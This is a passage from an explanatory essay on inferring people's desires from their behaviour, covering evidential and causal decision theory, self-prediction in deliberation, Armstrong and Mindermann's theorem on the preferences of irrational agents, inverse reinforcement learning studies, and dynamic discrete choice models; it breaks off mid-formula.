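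We could learn more by changing one thing at a time. If we convinced the second woman that a letter would raise her friend's chances by 0.3, writing would be worth 6 − 2 = 4 to her, and she would write. If we took over some of the third woman's other work, so that she gave up only 2 by writing, she would write too. Neither change would lead the first woman to write. But we couldn't conclude from one failed attempt that a woman doesn't care, because she might both think the letter useless and have something better to do. Writing would then still be worth −2 to her if we removed only one of these obstacles.

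An observer may also describe the desire wrongly. In Grant and Phillips-Brown's example, Millie is eating a chocolate chip cookie and says that she wants some milk but that the milk in the refrigerator is spoiled. Nothing stops her from drinking it, but she doesn't. If wanting milk means being disposed to do whatever she believes will result in her drinking milk, she seems not to want any. They argue that she does want milk, but that only certain kinds of milk would satisfy her desire.

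Someone else might say that Millie has a desire for any milk at all, but a stronger desire not to be ill. Both descriptions fit the fact that she left the spoiled milk alone. If we offered her fresh milk and she drank it, we could conclude that she had wanted milk of some kind, but we still couldn't tell which description was right.

These tests work because we can honestly offer Millie fresh milk or tell a woman that her letter would help. We can't test the picnicker this way, since nothing she could do would bring sun. We would expect her to do nothing about the weather whether she longs for sun, dreads it or doesn't care, so her inaction is no evidence of which is true.

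What people pay attention to can show that they care about a result without showing which result they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Katie, who wants Ohio State to win a football game and so pays attention to news of the game and to people discussing it. A woman who had bet against Ohio State would follow the game just as closely. Likewise, the picnicker might keep checking the forecast, but so would a farmer who needed rain. We would learn more from watching their faces when they heard the news.

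## Is wanting something the same as welcoming the news of it?

The picnicker's face when she hears the forecast may show which weather she wants, and Jeffrey's desirability measures how welcome the news would be. But people can welcome news of things they don't want. A mother is relieved to hear her newborn baby cry because it shows that the baby is breathing, though she would rather it breathed without crying. A person may likewise be glad to learn that she has done something because the act is a sign of something good, even if it did no good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes such an act as auspicious but not efficacious.

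According to *evidential decision theory*, which Jeffrey developed, a rational person chooses the act she would be most glad to learn she had performed. According to *causal decision theory*, she chooses the act that would bring about the best results. An observer needs to know which rule she follows to infer her beliefs and desires from her act.

### Two ways to value an act

A student decides not to study for an exam. If he is going to pass, he thinks, studying is wasted effort, and if he is going to fail, it is wasted too. His mistake is to ignore the fact that studying makes him more likely to pass. The evidential formula avoids this mistake by using the probability of each state given the act:

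V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S)

But one event can make another more probable without causing it. If a coin with an unknown bias lands heads, we should be more confident that the next toss will land heads, although the first toss doesn't affect the second.

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a paper first published in 1978, say that a person should ask what would happen if she performed each act. Their formula, which the philosopher Robert Stalnaker had suggested in a letter in 1972, is

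U(A) = Σ P(if I did A, S would be true) × u(A and S)

This formula can fail when an act leaves something to chance. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, gives the example of paying $100 for a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Perhaps it is not true that you would win if you took the bet, and not true that you would lose either. Both conditionals then get a probability of 0, so the bet gets a value of 0, and the formula permits you to take it even though doing so is certain to leave you at least $99 poorer.

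David Lewis avoided this problem in 1981 with the formula

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K)

Each K is a *dependency hypothesis*, a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does. It can include chances, such as that the coin would have an even chance of landing heads if she took the bet. In 1999 Joyce proposed a more general version:

U(A) = Σ P^A(W) × V(W)

Here W is a possible world, and P^A is how likely the agent thinks each world would be if she did A. We get P^A by moving the probability of each world where she doesn't do A to similar worlds where she does. Gallow proves that all three causal formulas agree when it is settled what each act would lead to, as in the next example.

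### The smoking gene

Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene makes people more likely to smoke and gives them a serious disease. *Rational Decision Theory* (1983) calls this kind of case *Fisher's smoking gene problem*, and it is a standard counterexample to Jeffrey's theory. A woman who knows these facts is deciding whether to smoke. The enjoyment of smoking is worth 10 to her, and having the gene is worth −100. She thinks that 80% of smokers and 20% of other people have the gene, and that there is a 50% chance she has it.

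| | Smoking | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| News value | 10 − 0.8 × 100 = −70 | −0.2 × 100 = −20 |
| Causal value | 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −40 | −0.5 × 100 = −50 |

We calculate the news value using the probability of the gene given each act. We calculate the causal value using 0.5 for both acts, because she already has the gene or lacks it and nothing she does will change that. Lewis's two dependency hypotheses here are that she has the gene whatever she does and that she lacks it whatever she does. Smoking is worth −90 if she has it and 10 if she lacks it, so the causal value of smoking is the average, −40.

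If she acts on causal value, she will smoke. She would be sorry to learn that she was going to, but only because of what that suggested about her genes. On the view that desire is a disposition to act, she wants to smoke. A measure based on how welcome the news would be gives the opposite result, so it can't measure wanting in this sense.

In *Causal decision theory* (1988, a reprint of his 1981 paper), Lewis calls abstaining in such cases "an irrational policy of managing the news". Most people would probably agree with him about smoking. *Egan and Agents* discusses a similar example from the philosopher Huw Price about Coco, who loves chocolate and gets migraines. Doctors discover that chocolate doesn't cause migraines, but the condition that causes them also makes people eat chocolate. It would be odd for Coco to give up chocolate after hearing this.

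Evidential decision theorists have a better case in *Newcomb's problem*, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A clear box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1 million or nothing. You can take only the closed box or take both. A very good predictor has already put the million in the closed box if he predicted that you would take only that box. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, supposes a 0.9 chance of finding the million if you take one box and a 0.1 chance if you take both. The news value of taking one box is then $900,000, against $101,000 for taking both. But whatever the closed box contains, you will get $1,000 more by taking both.

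People who take one box usually leave much richer than people who take both, which is the main argument for taking one. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor is rewarding people for being irrational, and that each person who took one box could have had another $1,000 by taking both. Since intelligent people still disagree about this, an observer can't assume that everyone acts on causal value.

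### Three women who don't smoke

Alice, Bridget and Carol all abstain from smoking. Alice knows about the gene and acts on news value. Bridget acts on causal value, but she has never heard of the gene and thinks smoking causes the disease. Carol knows about the gene and acts on causal value, but she dislikes smoking.

| | What she thinks smoking does | Smoking in itself | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
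|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Nothing, but it is a sign of the gene | 10 | −70 | −20 |
| Bridget | Raises the chance of disease from 0.2 to 0.8 | 10 | −70 | −20 |
| Carol | Nothing, but it is a sign of the gene | −10 | −60 | −50 |

We could try paying them to smoke. A payment worth 20 would persuade Carol but not the others, though it wouldn't persuade someone who disliked smoking much more than Carol does. No payment would distinguish Alice from Bridget, because each would need more than 50. Alice and Bridget have the same utilities and the same probabilities for the disease given each act. They differ in what they think causes the disease and in how they decide.

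A genetic test would help us tell Alice and Bridget apart. Once Alice knows whether she has the gene, she can't learn anything more about it from smoking, so she will smoke whatever the result. Bridget will still abstain. But if we saw only that a woman abstained before the test and smoked after it, we couldn't be sure she was like Alice. She might act on causal value but have been unable to enjoy a cigarette while she was worrying about the gene. We could also tell Bridget that smoking is harmless. If she believed us and started smoking, we could conclude that she had been abstaining because of what she thought smoking would do.

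The same doubt applies to Drèze's method, which infers from a person's choices which probabilities she can bring about. The letter writer gave her friend a 0.8 chance of the job if she wrote and 0.5 if she didn't, and we assumed she thought the letter would help. But if she acted on news value, she might think the letter would make no difference, and that people write such letters mostly for friends who are going to succeed anyway, yet she would make the same choices. Drèze's method would give us the right probabilities for each act, but we couldn't learn from it whether she believed she had any influence.

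Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that most causal decision theories add beliefs about causes to an older theory, usually Jeffrey's, and so have the same problem that many pairs of probability and desirability fit the same preferences. These theories also require an observer to find out what the person thinks causes what, which Hattiangadi and Stefánsson consider especially hard to infer from behaviour. In most everyday choices, the acts that are signs of good results also cause them, so even a long record of someone's choices may not show whether she follows Jeffrey's rule or a causal one.

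### Whether self-knowledge removes the difference

Some evidential decision theorists argue that Alice would smoke if she thought about her own motives. The gene presumably makes people smoke by giving them a craving. If Alice notices that she has the craving, she already has the bad news, and smoking adds nothing to it. If the craving makes her 80% sure that she has the gene, whether or not she smokes, then the news value of smoking is 10 − 80 = −70, and that of abstaining is −80. Smoking comes out 10 ahead whatever probability she gives the gene, as long as it is the same for both acts.

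Philosophers call this the *tickle defence*, because the craving is like a tickle that reveals the hidden cause. Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a rational person doesn't need a special sensation. A common cause can only make her choose something by influencing her beliefs and desires, so she only needs to know those. Jeffrey took a similar view. If they are right, an observer can ignore the difference between the two rules when the person knows her own beliefs and desires.

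Lewis objected that some people don't know their own beliefs and desires, or don't choose on the basis of them, and that a theory of rational choice should give them the right advice too. Paul Horwich added that someone might know her motives but not how they lead to her choice. The gene might also influence that step, and then smoking would still be news that she has the gene.

Brian Skyrms raised a different problem, about how deliberation ends. Huttegger explains it with Newcomb's problem, but it also arises for Alice. At first, her probability of having the gene is 0.6 higher if she smokes than if she abstains. While this gap exceeds 0.1, abstaining has the higher news value, because the bad news outweighs the 10 she would get from smoking. So she starts to lean towards abstaining. Skyrms assumed that the gap shrinks towards zero as she becomes certain of what she will do. When it reaches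 0.1, the two acts have the same news value. If she became any surer that she would abstain, the gap would fall below 0.1 and smoking would look better, which would make her less sure again. She therefore remains almost certain that she will abstain but never fully decides to.

Huttegger replies that she has no reason to stop thinking when the two acts have equal value. Smoking would still be some evidence of the gene, so she has more to learn about her motives. In his model, she keeps learning until the acts are no longer evidence about the hidden cause. Smoking then has the higher value, and she becomes certain that she will smoke. This is a good answer to Skyrms, but it assumes that she expects her reflection to remove the correlation completely. Huttegger accepts that the two theories can still disagree when someone expects not to be fully effective as an agent. According to the Stanford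 Encyclopedia, they may also disagree when a predictor knows more about how a person decides than the person does.

*Metatickles and Ratificationism* also objects that removing the correlation guarantees the right choice only when one act is better in every state, as smoking is here. The reply is therefore strongest in the smoking case. Even there, an observer who sees Alice abstain would need to know how well she understands herself before concluding that she doesn't act on news value.

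### Betting on one's own choice

The woman's 0.5 chance of having the gene depends on how likely she thinks she is to smoke. If *p* is her probability that she will, then

0.8 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.5

and *p* is 0.5. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn would object to giving her such a probability while she is still making up her mind. In Levi's phrase, deliberation crowds out prediction. People sometimes take this to mean that it would be contradictory for her to have one, but Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, says that he and Spohn claim only that it would play no useful role in her deliberation, unless we add further assumptions.

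Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, summarises their argument about betting as the claim that a person's willingness to bet on an option depends on what she stands to gain and how much she likes the option, not on the odds. Suppose a woman in a café prefers tea to coffee and would need to be paid £5 to switch. We offer her one of these tickets.

| Ticket | Price | Gain if she wins | What she does | What a betting quotient would suggest |
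|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 if she orders coffee | £90 | £10 | Buys it and orders coffee | Coffee has a probability of at least 0.9 |
| £20 if she orders coffee | £10 | £10 | Buys it and orders coffee | Coffee has a probability of at least 0.5 |
| £4 if she orders coffee | £1 | £3 | Refuses it and orders tea | Coffee has a probability of at most 0.25 |
| £100 if she orders tea | £99 | £1 | Buys it and orders tea | Tea has a probability of at least 0.99 |

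De Finetti's method would give absurd results here, because she can make sure that any ticket she buys wins. The bets on coffee are really offers to pay her to drink it. We can learn from them that she would switch for £10 but not for £3, which is evidence about her desires but not about what she expected to order before we made the offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares such a bet to a thermometer that changes the temperature of the liquid it measures.

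She may still have had an expectation, since it seems possible to think "I'll probably have tea" while reading the menu. Joyce argued in 2002 that a person can have beliefs, while deliberating, about what she will do, even though we can't measure them with bets. He also pointed out that one can calculate an act's value in causal decision theory without them. Alan Hájek goes further in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), where he rejects the main arguments against such beliefs and suggests several uses for them.

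These beliefs may still differ from her beliefs about the weather. In 2007 Joyce argued that someone who regards herself as free need not base them on her past behaviour, because her decision is itself evidence of what she will do. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) similarly argues that, until shown wrong, we can go straight from our reasons for doing something to believing that we will do it. If so, an observer who is confident that the woman will order tea today, because she has ordered it every day for a year, can't assume that she is equally confident.

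In the smoking case, this uncertainty doesn't change which act has the higher causal value. If the woman became sure she would smoke, her probability for the gene would rise to 0.8, but smoking would still be better than abstaining by 10. In other cases, a person's expectation about her own choice can change which act looks best. Gibbard and Harper describe a man who can spend the night in Damascus or Aleppo and will survive only if Death goes to the other city. Death has already predicted which city the man will choose, and will go there. Suppose the man thinks the prediction has a 0.9 chance of being right, whichever city he chooses.

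| Man's probability of staying in Damascus | His probability that Death is in Damascus | City with the higher causal value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 | Aleppo |
| 0.25 | 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3 | Damascus |

Whether the man expects to be in Damascus or Aleppo, the other city looks safer to him. If we saw him set out for Aleppo, we couldn't tell whether he preferred Aleppo or had been expecting to stay in Damascus. We couldn't find out by offering him bets on where he would go, because a large enough prize would give him a new reason to go to the city he bet on. We could ask him where he expected to go, but he might change his mind as soon as he had told us.

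## What can be inferred if the agent may be irrational?

The behaviour of the man fleeing Death is hard to interpret, but we have assumed that he heads for whichever city he thinks is safer. For most of the inferences so far, we have likewise assumed that people maximise expected utility by one formula or another. But people overlook things, misjudge how long a job will take and give in to temptation. If we don't know how well someone acts on his desires, we can infer much less about them from his actions.

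Suppose a man loses a game of chess. Early on he sensibly brought out a knight, but later he took a pawn instead of moving his queen out of danger, and he lost the queen. He may have wanted to win and made a mistake, as most onlookers would say, or he may have wanted to lose, perhaps to please his opponent, and played the early moves well to hide it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that more games can't settle the matter unless we assume something about how the man chooses. Their paper is about *inverse reinforcement learning*, a branch of machine learning that develops methods for working out an agent's goals from its behaviour.

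### Policies, rewards and planners

A *policy* π gives the action a person would take in every situation. A *reward function* R gives a number from −1 to 1 for each action in each situation, and it represents what the person wants. A *planner* p is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner covers everything between wanting and acting, including false beliefs, limited foresight and bad habits. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with a policy if

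p(R) = π

The theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because we can choose a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the policy. So behaviour alone doesn't exclude any desire. In the umbrella case, the difference between the two men's desires had to exactly cancel the difference between their beliefs, because both men maximised expected utility. Here, we can choose any desires and still find a planner that produces the same behaviour.

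The table gives five explanations of the chess player's moves.

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To win | Picks the move that looks best for winning, but overlooks threats to his queen |
| Nothing | Makes these moves whatever he wants |
| To make exactly the moves he made | Picks the move with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid exactly the moves he made | Picks the move with the lowest immediate reward |
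| To lose | Picks the move that looks worst for losing, but overlooks threats to his queen |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three explanations in the middle of the table *degenerate*. The one with no desires uses the planner from the proof. The next gives a reward of 1 to bringing out the knight in the early position and to taking the pawn in the later one, and 0 to every other move. A *greedy* planner, which always takes the highest immediate reward, then makes exactly the moves the man made, so by this standard he played perfectly. The last changes each 1 to −1 and has the planner pick the lowest immediate reward.

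We can reverse the signs of any explanation this way. If −p is the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

If the agent may be irrational, the same actions can fit opposite desires. A man who makes a mistake in a game could want to win and have chosen one move badly, or he could want to lose and keep choosing moves that don't help him do so. Even a champion who wins every game might want to lose every game and always choose the worst moves for that purpose.

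A small example shows how little we can learn about the man's goal from his policy. Suppose there are only two positions, with two moves in each, so there are four possible policies. The man may want to win, want to lose or not care. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each of these three goals, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 planners. For each goal, 16 of the 64 planners produce the moves we saw. If we initially thought all 64 were equally likely whatever the man's goal, watching him play wouldn't change our opinion about his goal.

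### Why watching longer doesn't help

The theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the man would do in every possible position, so she would learn nothing new from watching another game. This ambiguity is worse than the one that arises with a rational agent. Armstrong and Mindermann say we could remove the ambiguity about a rational agent, except for the scale of the rewards, by observing the agent in enough different environments.

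*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the paper, points out that if two explanations predict the same behaviour, no observed behaviour can change their relative probability. The post compares this to a theory that invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could refute the angel theory without also refuting general relativity. The difference hardly matters to a physicist who only wants predictions, but a difference in desires does matter to someone who wants to help the chess player, because they have to know whether to help him win.

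A comment on the post gives the example of a man who drinks coffee every morning. We might say that he doesn't really want coffee and drinks it only because he can't wake up otherwise. We could also say that he really wants heroin, since he would keep taking it once he had tried it, and that he is making a mistake by not trying it. Both explanations can fit everything he does, and a helper who acted on the wrong one could do great harm.

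In 2017, Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a related theorem that limits how safely a helper can act without knowing what a person wants. The helper's *regret* is the difference between the reward the person could have had and the reward he gets. Suppose the result the chess player wants is worth 1 to him and the other is worth −1, and that the helper can decide the game. If she makes him win, her regret is 0 if he wanted to win and 2 if he wanted to lose. Tossing a coin gives her an expected regret of 1 either way. The theorem implies that she can't guarantee a lower expected regret, because whatever she does, some reward function will give her at least half of the largest possible regret.

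### Does the simplest explanation win?

The degenerate explanations look contrived, and scientists usually prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference, known as *Occam's razor*, doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. A number made of a million nines has low complexity, because a short program can print it.

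Suppose we have found the simplest planner and reward function compatible with the man's policy. If we add a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function, we have a program for the policy. Another short instruction turns the policy into the greedy explanation, by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to anything else. So

K(greedy explanation) ≤ K(simplest explanation) + c

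where K is complexity and *c* is the length of the added instructions. The same argument works for the other two degenerate explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe these explanations as among the simplest, meaning that they are longer than the simplest one by at most a constant such as *c*. The constant does not depend on how complicated the person's behaviour is, because the added instructions are the same for everyone. If the simplest explanation were a million bits long and the instructions were 200 bits, no degenerate explanation would need more than 1,000,200 bits.

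Reversing the signs also adds very little length, and perhaps none, since a program that scores a win as 1 and a loss as −1 and picks the highest score is as long as one that scores a win as −1 and a loss as 1 and picks the lowest. Simplicity therefore gives us no good reason to say that the man wants to win rather than lose.

But an explanation within a constant of the simplest one can still be much less probable. People who turn complexity into probability usually halve the probability for each extra bit, so an explanation that is 200 bits longer is 2²⁰⁰ times less likely. An anonymous reviewer for NIPS (2018), the conference that published the paper, made a similar objection to an earlier version of the proof. The reviewer pointed out that if the constant is large, an enormous number of explanations are about as simple as the degenerate ones, so the authors should say how large it can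 be.

### Is the true explanation more complex?

To show that Occam's razor would mislead us, Armstrong and Mindermann also have to argue that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones. They present this as a conjecture and give three reasons for it.

A full explanation of human behavior is complex partly because it has to describe human errors in detail. In experiments on *anchoring*, people changed how much they would pay for things after thinking about an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number. A full explanation would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate explanations contain no such information, and the greedy one, for example, implies that people never make mistakes.

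They also argue that people don't agree on what counts as a mistake. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's lotteries, the respondents disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An explanation that settles such questions has to contain information that isn't in the policy. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive people's goals from their behaviour and haven't found one.

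These arguments show that the accepted explanation is complex, but the policy is complex too, and only the relative length of the explanations matters. For example, a chess program might look three moves ahead and pick the move most likely to win. The shortest description of its policy is probably the program itself, which consists of a goal and a way of pursuing it. The greedy explanation would have to add something to this program, so it would be slightly longer. If people's desires and reasoning generate their behaviour in a similar way, the accepted explanation might be the simplest.

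We don't know whether people are like this. The shortest account of a person's behaviour may describe a brain in which nothing corresponds neatly to a reward function. We would then have to add information about which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and this could take far more than 200 bits. Even if the conjecture is false, reversing the signs remains a problem, because a chess program that tries to win is no simpler than one that prefers losing and picks the worst move for achieving a loss.

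### Choosing the language

The length of a program depends on the language we write it in, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their result is false in some languages. For example, a language could use the symbol 0 for the accepted explanation of the man's behaviour and require a million symbols for every other explanation. An explanation's complexity in two languages differs by at most the length of a program that translates between them, but that program can be arbitrarily long.

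They therefore restrict the result to *reasonable* languages, in which a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing a sign, take little space. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but theirs seems easy to meet. Anyone who designed a language to favour the accepted explanation would already need to know that explanation, so the language wouldn't help them discover it.

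Measuring simplicity by running time as well as length doesn't exclude the greedy explanation either. The greedy planner could be slow, because it has to compare every legal move with the one the policy would make. With 30 legal moves, it would run the policy 30 times. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that a planner can check whether a reward function has this special form and, if so, run the policy just once.

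Requiring a simple reward function or a simple planner doesn't help either. The man who wants nothing has the simplest possible reward function, and the greedy planner is about as simple as planners get. If we required the two to be equally complex, we could still use one degenerate explanation for some positions and another for the rest.

### Assuming that people are nearly rational

Since behaviour and simplicity aren't enough, an observer has to assume something about how people choose. The usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is that they make mistakes at random, and make costly mistakes less often. In the most common version, called *Boltzmann rationality*, the probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value:

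P(action) ∝ e^(value of the action)

If one move is worth 2 to the man and the only other is worth 1, he makes the better move about 73% of the time. This rules out the explanation that he wants to lose but picks moves that are bad for losing, because someone who wanted to lose would usually pick moves that helped him lose.

But many human mistakes aren't random. If the chess player takes a pawn and loses his queen in every game, an observer who assumes random mistakes will eventually conclude that he prefers pawns to queens. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. If we assume his errors are random, we can't tell whether he underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted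 to finish even later. We choose the first explanation because we know that people tend to underestimate how long things take.

A known bias can even make someone's desires easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards she prefers, so her route doesn't reveal her preference. An overly optimistic person risks the hole and heads for the reward she likes better. But if we don't know that she is overly optimistic, we might think she wants the reward much more than she does.

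### Learning biases from known goals

Shah and colleagues tested whether a computer could learn a person's biases instead of being told about them. They simulated 12 agents that moved around a grid in search of rewards. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or were overconfident or underconfident that their moves would succeed. Half of the agents also made random mistakes. The researchers inferred each agent's goals in several ways, then measured how much of the possible reward a perfect planner would obtain by pursuing those goals.

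| Method | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the agent plans perfectly | 67% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 80% |
| Learn the planner from 7,000 tasks with known goals | 90% |
| Start from a perfect planner, then learn the planner and goals together | 86% |
| Learn the planner and goals together without that start | 3% |

The last method illustrates the theorem, because it was very bad at inferring the agents' goals but predicted their actions better than the other methods did. For the agent that planned perfectly, it predicted 72% of the actions correctly in new grids with the same rewards, compared with 64% for the method that started from a perfect planner. Predicting someone's actions well is therefore no evidence that we have understood what they want.

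The two more successful methods both assume that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a very strong assumption. One also needs tasks where we already know the goal, and the other needs the agent to be close to rational. The neural network that learned the planners also introduced errors of its own. When the agent planned perfectly, an exact planning method obtained 98% of the possible reward, compared with 87% for the network trained on known goals. All of the agents were simulated, so we can't tell from this experiment how well the methods would work with people.

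In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer goals directly from behaviour, without a planner, using examples of behaviour paired with the goals behind it. They prove that with enough data the method infers goals as well as the behaviour allows, even if the behaviour is very poor or consists of gestures. The method did nearly as well as possible on the kind of task that Shah and colleagues had used.

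The proof requires people to behave the same way during training as they do later. We could ask the chess player to win some games and lose others, and learn how he plays in each case. But he might lose differently when secretly trying to please his opponent than when we told him to lose. We would also have to believe that he really adopted the goals we gave him, which we can't establish from his moves alone.

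### Modelling particular mistakes

Psychologists know a good deal about some biases, so we could model those biases and look for the desires that, combined with them, best fit the behaviour. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, which makes people value things much more when they are about to get them. In their formula, a reward *d* days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 1, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55. But $100 in 30 days is worth about 3.2 and $110 in 31 days about 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the $110, then changes her mind on day 30.

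In one example, a woman takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop on the way. An identical donut shop was closer to where she started. If she had wanted a donut all along, she should have gone to the closer shop, and if she was determined to eat at the café, she should have kept walking. The model can explain her route as that of someone who preferred the café, failed to foresee the temptation and gave in to it.

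When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the route without telling them what the woman knew, many gave other explanations. Some thought she didn't know the closer shop was open, and others thought she preferred the second shop's donuts. So the same walk could result from a false belief, a different desire or a lack of self-control. The model assigns each explanation a probability, but this depends partly on how likely we thought the explanation was to begin with.

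In another example, an agent chose a donut shop twice and the café once, and once took a long detour that avoided temptation. The model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of 50 participants agreed. These figures favor the café only weakly, and the agreement shows only that the model's assumptions are similar to the participants'. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need other ways to test such models.

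Attributing the wrong mistake to an agent is also risky. Schwarzer and colleagues review proofs that an incorrect account of how people choose almost always leads to incorrect inferences about their goals. In some settings with continuous actions, such as steering, a tiny error in that account can cause an enormous error in the inferred goals.

Recent work has extended the approach to other kinds of mistake. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that learns from two sets of demonstrations, in which a person pays attention to different things. The method allows the person's errors to differ between the two sets but assumes that her goal is the same in both. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study someone who acts badly because she is still learning. They assume that her performance improves over time in a specified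 way, and prove that some methods can then infer her goals with guaranteed accuracy, while in other cases no such guarantee is possible. Neither approach would help with someone who keeps making the same mistake, such as a chess player who never learns to protect his queen.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge one another's desires and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Since behaviour and simplicity can't account for this agreement, they conclude that people must share further assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions*. They also compare their theorem to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison seems loose, because what the chess player wants isn't a matter of what ought to be, even if we can't discover it from his moves.

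They give the example of a woman playing poker against Bob. Only one of the 990 hands that Bob could hold would beat hers, but he has been betting very confidently. Instead of folding, she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want his money and have estimated her chances from the cards. Or she may be attracted to him, have inferred from his confidence that he has the winning hand, and want to flatter him by letting him win a large sum. The two explanations involve opposite desires and opposite beliefs about who will win.

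Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that we could tell them apart by looking at how she decides. If she were a computer program, we could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she called when those chances were good or bad. We would still have to be sure that a variable named "chance of winning" really represented her chance of winning. With a person, we would have to work out what states of her brain represent, which is much harder. We could also watch what she did when she knew Bob's cards, but we could learn her desires from this only by assuming that she wasn't trying to fail.

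Knowing an agent's complete program may not be enough to determine what it wants. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent that repeatedly presses one of two buttons and changes to the other whenever an outsider presses a switch. We could say that the agent wants to press the first button and the switch interferes with this, or that it wants to press whichever button the outsider has selected. Both descriptions are consistent with the agent's program.

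A similar question arises when a man buys something after seeing an advertisement. We would probably say that the advertisement helped him get what he wanted if it informed him, but made him act against his own wishes if it manipulated him. His policy includes the purchase in either case, so we can't tell the two cases apart without some prior view of what he wanted.

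## How much can be recovered from records of behaviour?

An observer who assumes that people plan well, apart from random influences, can learn much more about their desires than one who allows for any kind of irrationality. But even a long record of someone's choices leaves a lot open, because people often choose things for what they lead to later. For example, a bus company's manager replaces an engine because of what he expects to happen otherwise, so his choice depends on his forecasts as well as his costs.

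Economists call models of such sequences *dynamic discrete choice*, while computer scientists study them as inverse reinforcement learning. In their survey of both fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) show that the two have arrived at nearly the same mathematics. But economists want to predict how people would respond to something nobody has tried, such as a large cut in Denmark's very high tax on new cars, while computer scientists mostly want a machine to act as a skilled person would. In the largest application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers inferred travellers' preferences between routes from 110 million trips on Google Maps, and used them to improve the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

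### Nine unknowns and two frequencies

Suppose the bus manager checks an engine every month. It is either sound or worn, and he can keep it or replace it. He values an action *a* in a state *s* at

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Here *r* is the reward he gets this month, P(s′ | s, a) is how likely he thinks the engine is to be in state s′ next month, and V(s′) is how well he expects to do from then on. The *discount factor* β, between 0 and 1, is the weight he gives next month relative to this one.

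If this were the whole story, he would always do the same thing in the same state, and real people don't. Economists assume that he also responds to things the observer can't see, such as a busy week in the workshop. Computer scientists often assume instead that he gets some value from varying his choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that, with the usual assumptions about the unseen influences, no record of behaviour could distinguish these two accounts. In both, the probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value, as in Boltzmann rationality, so

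log(frequency of replacing / frequency of keeping) = Q(replace) − Q(keep)

If a manager replaces worn engines three times as often as he keeps them, replacing one is worth log 3, or about 1.1, more to him than keeping it. The frequencies don't show how good or bad either option is on its own.

The observer has only two frequencies, one for sound engines and one for worn ones, but nine unknowns: a reward and a belief about next month's engine for each action in each state, and the discount factor. Rawat and Rust's formula gives 11 because it includes two beliefs for each action in each state, although the two must add up to 1, and only two of the four rewards. On either count, there are far more unknowns than frequencies.

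The record doesn't even show whether the manager plans ahead. Rawat and Rust point out that we can fit anyone's behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its frequency. With these rewards, the manager would expect to do equally well from either state, so he would have no reason to think about next month. This is like explaining the chess player's moves by saying that he wanted to make exactly those moves.

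### Rewards that leave behaviour unchanged

Now suppose we know the manager's beliefs and his discount factor. There are still four rewards and only two frequencies, which leaves two numbers free, one for each state. We can choose any number h(s) for each state and replace his rewards with

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ P(s′ | s, a) × h(s′) − h(s)

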